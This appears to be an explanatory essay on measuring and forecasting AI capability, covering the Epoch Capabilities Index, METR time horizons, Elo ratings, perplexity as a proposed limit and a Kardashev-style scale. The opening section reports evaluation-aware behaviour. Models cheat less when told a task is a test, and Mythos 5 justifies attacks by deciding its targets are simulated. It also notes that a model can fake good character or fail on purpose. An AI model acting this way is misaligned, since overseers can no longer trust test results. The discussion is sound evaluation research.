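Propensity is hard to measure because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

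The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. How often the model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. If it does so almost everywhere, its behaviour in tests may be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, but if it rarely does so outside tests, good results may be only weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

There is some evidence that suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task,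 and peralice calls it very tentative.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the recreated attacks, Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning, on bad grounds, that its targets were only simulated. So testers have to measure the effect of suspicion, rather than assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has not done this for Mythos 5.2. The company reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It said little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

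Testers could estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and by checking records of real use. This will get harder as models improve and notice subtler clues. A model can fake good character for as long as it can tell when someone is watching. It can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem, although it can hide that ability by failing on purpose.

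### Does ethics belong in a measure of intelligence?

The case for leaving ethics out is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a system gets the same credit for reaching a cruel goal as for a kind one. Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties, none of them moral, and treat alignment with human values as a propensity to be evaluated separately. A single score that included good behaviour could make a very capable but dangerous system look less capable than it was, a mistake that a safety test should prevent.

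One reason to include ethics is that moral reasoning is also cognitive work. Hospital ethics committees, judges and parents all do it, and some do it better than others. Zhu and Lazar divide it into noticing the relevant facts, seeing why they matter, weighing them, and recommending an action that fits. A system that was very bad at these tasks could hardly exceed humans on virtually everything. Moral realists have a further reason, because they think there are moral truths to discover, and a superintelligence that missed them would have an incomplete understanding of the world.

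Moral reasoning belongs in a profile of abilities, but moral behaviour needs a separate score that greater ability can't raise. Some philosophers would object that real moral competence can't be split this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. A benchmark can still measure reasoning and behaviour separately without settling whether a system truly cares about anyone. For example, it can report how well the system reasons about a patient's refusal of treatment, and how often it respects that refusal when it has the power to ignore it.

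## Joining the results into one scale and forecasting from it

Separate scores for mathematics, research, persuasion and ethics describe a system well, but forecasters also want a single number they can follow for years. They can't get one by averaging percentages, because AI models don't all take the same tests. If a model from 2023 scored 90% on a school exam that testers have since abandoned, and a model from 2026 scored 40% on research problems, an average would rank the older model higher.

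### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers. Many use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the students together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied a similar method to AI models, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

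expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability increases.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

Suppose we test model A on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model B on the medium one and a hard one. All three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and we set the medium one's difficulty at 150.

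| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model A (140) | Model B (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 88% | not taken (98% predicted) |
| Medium | 150 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 170 | not taken (5% predicted) | 27% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α, where *p* is the score. On the medium benchmark, A's 27% puts it 10 points below the difficulty, at 140, and B's 73% puts it 10 points above, at 160. A's 88% on the easy benchmark then puts that benchmark's difficulty 20 points below A, and B's 27% on the hard one puts its difficulty 10 points above B. We can predict the two missing scores from these values.

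The comparison depends entirely on the medium benchmark. Without it, we could add 100 points to both B and the hard benchmark, and the formula would fit the observed scores just as well.

In practice Epoch AI fits many models and benchmarks at once and estimates the slopes too. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

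Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 while ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models of similar ability, but it also saturates sooner.

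### When a model solves every question

Suppose a new model answers all 500 questions on the hard benchmark correctly. If its capability were 230, it would have about a 29% chance of doing so, assuming its errors are independent. At 250 the chance would be 85%, and at 300 about 99.9%. The higher we set the capability, the better it fits the perfect score, so the best estimate is infinity, and the score can give only a lower limit for the model's capability.

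Epoch AI's software can't process scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes 100% to 99.9%. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but that figure reflects the rounding rule rather than the model's performance. Epoch AI limits this distortion by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If a model saturated all but three benchmarks, Epoch AI couldn't rate it until someone wrote harder tests.

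Mistakes in an answer key lower a benchmark's ceiling. If 5% of the key is wrong, the formula would put even a flawless model only 29 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

### The index so far

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 or 169 |
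| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. The best models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, gaining 14 points on the scale would raise its expected score to 75% if the benchmark's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, or to 95% if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's.

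GPT-6 Astra has two values because Epoch AI gave it 166 in one report and 169 in its newsletter of 11 November. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so a model's value can change even if the model doesn't. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in an earlier analysis and 153.1 in September's.

The anchors can magnify such changes. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, is 1.8 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If new data reduced the estimated gap between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by 8%, the ratio would rise to 1.95 and Astra's value to 169 without any new tests of Astra. A change of method may also have contributed, since September's analysis estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 random resamples, while the current methodology uses a Bayesian model. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Fable 5, for example, has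 a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Epoch AI had calculated the trend from data up to 1 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for 12 November, so the score is at the upper limit. But if the later calculation raised Fable 5.2's score in the same way as Astra's, the earlier one would have given Fable 5.2 about 171, only about 3 points above the trend.

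### What a single number hides

The index has no human score, because Epoch AI fits it only to AI models' scores. Adding people as another test-taker would be difficult. Suppose people score 95% on one benchmark and 5% on another, while AI models find the two equally hard. If both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, the first result puts people at about 174 and the second at about 116, so no single value fits both.

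An average can also rise while the weakest ability stays the same or declines. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, although its presentation rating was lower.

Item response theory can make this problem worse. If every model scores about 40% on a benchmark of some neglected ability, regardless of how well it does on other benchmarks, the best-fitting slope is close to zero and the benchmark has almost no influence on the models' index values. A lack of progress on that ability therefore barely lowers the index, even if the ability is essential for superintelligence. Testers need to publish the lowest scores next to the index.

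### Time horizons

Other scales use different units, so an equal step means something different on each.

| Scale | What an equal step means | Does it continue above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor | yes, while unsolved benchmarks remain |
| Time horizon | tasks take people twice as long | only for tasks that people can finish |
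| Demand level | the share of people who could succeed falls by the same factor | not beyond the best living person |
| Elo rating | odds of winning multiply by the same factor | yes, but only relative to rivals |

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It first records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rates, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%.

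Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and its odds of success fall by 45% each time the task length doubles. It would succeed on about 92% of 15-minute tasks but only 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success would be 48 minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean people can leave it alone for four hours. The horizon is also measured by how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model works.

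METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to five months. At that pace, the best models would have reached about 26 hours by November 2026.

The estimate becomes very uncertain when testers run out of long tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model completes 90% of them. If its odds of success fall by 45% with each doubling of task length, its horizon is about 100 hours. If they fall by 63%, it is about 37 hours. The results on shorter tasks may be too close to perfect to show which rate is right. Testers could add longer tasks, but they would have to pay people to spend weeks on each one.

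Each doubling of the time horizon may represent equal progress in some circumstances. If a system has a constant 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it has an even chance of working for 69 hours without one. Halving the error rate doubles this to 138 hours. But a system that learned to notice and repair all its mistakes could finish work of any length, so a limited improvement could make its horizon infinite. Longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the horizon measures both persistence and expertise.

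The scale can extend beyond what one person could do in a career if testers use the time teams take. But it can't include tasks that people could never do, because those tasks have no human completion time.

### Demand levels and Elo ratings

In 2025 Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed rating each question on 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, for the abilities it demands and other features. A language model assigns the levels by following written descriptions. A system's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. These abilities form a profile rather than one number, and help to predict how the system will do on a new question.

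Testers can tie such levels to the share of people who could succeed, so that one person in ten could meet a level-1 demand, one in 100 a level-2 demand, and so on. A level then means the same thing in every field and doesn't change when AI improves, which makes the scale good for forecasting. But with 8 billion people alive, the scale runs out of real people just before level 10. Level 11 would require one person in 100 billion, and testers would have to guess what that imaginary person could do.

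If ability follows a bell curve, each tenfold step in rarity takes a smaller gain in ability than the one before. Moving from one in ten to one in 100 takes about 1.05 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), while moving from one in a billion to one in 10 billion takes only 0.36. A system whose ability improved at a steady rate would therefore seem to speed up on this scale as it approached the best people.

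Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the results of contests. The expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a score of about 91%. Epoch AI uses the same curve, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of an opponent's rating. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win about 63% of comparisons between the two.

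Equal Elo steps mean equal changes in the odds of winning, but those odds depend on the contest as well as the players. In a card game with so much luck that a perfect player beats an average one only 70% of the time, the perfect player would be rated 147 points higher. Judges can have a similar effect on ratings of written work. If they can't recognise what the stronger system does better, they choose almost at random, and the ratings stay close together even if one system is far more capable.

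### Perplexity as a yardstick

All these scales need tasks, but developers have long used another measure, called loss, that needs only text. During pretraining, before a language model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

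Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the next four tokens in a text. Its loss, the average of −ln(*p*), is 1.15, and its perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among about 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's own figures and proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, and Pachocki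 expects the next set of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2.0 when those abilities appear.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested using perplexity to help limit superhuman AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before going past each one. Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

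No point on the perplexity scale marks human ability, so a loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly more capable than people. Researchers would have to find that out with other tests and then choose a target loss to match.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

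**It misses reinforcement learning**, the later stage of training in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reward good results. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
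| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. (Anthropic's index is a modified version of Epoch AI's with many private benchmarks, so the two are not directly comparable, as *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the organisation's work, explains.)

Developers could cheat by changing how they train or test a model so that its loss looks worse while it remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up, but could still be extremely capable.

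**It could encourage riskier training.** If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

The first objection also matters to forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points between the same two models, so a forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed almost three years of progress.

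Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company tests its models on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Testers could fix both problems by using the same secret text for every company and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

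Loss can keep falling after a model passes human level, but only down to a floor, because some text is impossible to predict. Nobody knows where that floor is, so equal falls in loss don't necessarily mean equal progress. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and could be part of a wider system. That seems right. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

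### From a trend to a date

To forecast a date, we need a trend and a threshold. We set the threshold at a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours. This is far below superintelligence, but it is easy to state.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours would have to double 8.6 times to reach the 2,000-hour mark. We can convert this mark to the index by comparing how fast the two measures have grown. Since late 2024 the index has gained about 14 points a year, and the horizon has doubled every five months if the estimate above is right, so each doubling corresponds to about 6 index points. Opus 4.5 had an index of 150, and adding 8.6 doublings puts the mark at about 200.

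| Scale and assumption | When a model reaches the mark |
|---|---|
| Index gains 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174 | September 2028 |
| Index follows Epoch AI's trend line, ignoring Fable 5.2's lead | early 2029 |
| Horizon doubles every five months | mid-2029 |
| Horizon doubles every seven months | December 2030 |
| Horizon gains 3.5 hours every year | about the year 2600 |

The last row assumes that the horizon grows each year by the number of hours it would have gained in the year to November 2025 if it doubled every seven months. This is also a straight line, but on a scale of hours instead of their logarithm. Epoch AI uses the logarithm because past progress is roughly linear on that scale. This is a good reason to prefer the first four rows, but it does not guarantee that the line will stay straight.

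Forecasts that assume different doubling times diverge more the further away the target is. The research organisation in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence does 100,000 person-years of work. If we treated that as a single task of 200 million hours, AI would be able to complete it in 2036 if the length of tasks it can do doubled every five months, and in 2040 if it doubled every seven. Treating the work as a single task is itself doubtful, because ten thousand people working together are not like one person working for a very long time.

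The forecast also depends on what drives the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5, growing investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, and they round the combined figure down to ten. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would increase only 4.5 times a year. Assuming each tenfold increase adds 14 index points, the index would then rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14, which would move its forecast date from September 2028 to about September 2029. If AI sped up AI research, the date would be earlier.

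### Checking forecasts against surprises

The trend has already changed once. The line for models without reasoning reaches about 146 when extended from September 2024 to November 2026. The best model actually scored 174, which that line would not reach until 2031. A trend's prediction interval allows for ordinary variation, but not for a new training method.

The mathematics results of 2026 are a harder test, because forecasters had to predict a particular ability. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on a revised version. The index rose by 11 to 14 points between the two models, which implies a score of 82% to 89% if the slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, but only 52% to 58% with WeirdML's slope. So forecasters could have used the index to predict a large jump only if they had chosen a steep slope, and even then their forecast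 would have been too low.

Open problems are worse for forecasting, because most models score zero on them until one succeeds. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős in its main test. If its successors gain 14 points on the combined scale in a year, the expected score under the same conditions would be about 8% with WeirdML's slope and 36% with ARC-AGI's. We can't tell from one result near zero which slope is right. For a single famous problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters had no success rate to work from. Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint about perplexity from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

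Forecasters can therefore trust a predicted date for an index reaching a given value more than a predicted date for a particular achievement. They should record both kinds of forecast in advance, with probabilities, and later check how often they were right.

### A scale with a threshold for superintelligence

An index value of 200 has no special meaning, so a forecast of when AI will reach it is not a forecast of superintelligence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale with explicit levels. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can use. Level 0 is simple office automation, level 4 is full AGI, and level 5 is superintelligence, which Chojecki describes as better than humans at any task.

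The scale has ten components:

- autonomy
- generality
- planning
- memory
- use of tools
- self-revision
- coordination with others
- control of a body
- accuracy of its model of the world
- economic output

For each component, testers choose a lower anchor, such as a good current system, and an upper one, such as a team of experts. Results at or below the lower anchor score 0, and results at or above the upper one score 1. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the component scores together instead of adding them. It gives uneven systems a lower score than an ordinary average would, and a zero on any component with nonzero weight makes the whole index zero.

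The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose system X scores 0.1 on control of a body and 0.9 on everything else, while system Y scores 0.6 on everything.

| Weight of bodily control | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.8, X would pass or fail depending on the weight given to bodily control. If that weight were 30%, X would fall behind Y. No experiment can show which weight is correct, because the choice depends on what people want the word "superintelligence" to mean. The score also depends on the anchors. If the lower anchor is 20, a raw score of 60 becomes 0.5 with an upper anchor of 100, but 0.67 with an upper anchor of 80.

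Because of the cap, a system that equals a team of experts also gets the same score as one that far exceeds it. Chojecki therefore adds a measure of self-improvement, the growth in capability for each unit of resources that the system decides to use. He also proves that a level-3 system will eventually reach level 5 if it improves fast enough and meets certain other conditions.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A system that gains 10 points in every round of self-improvement will eventually pass any finite score, but if its gains halve each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it will never gain more than 20 points in total. The theorem can't show which pattern real systems will follow, so forecasters would have to measure the gains from round to round.
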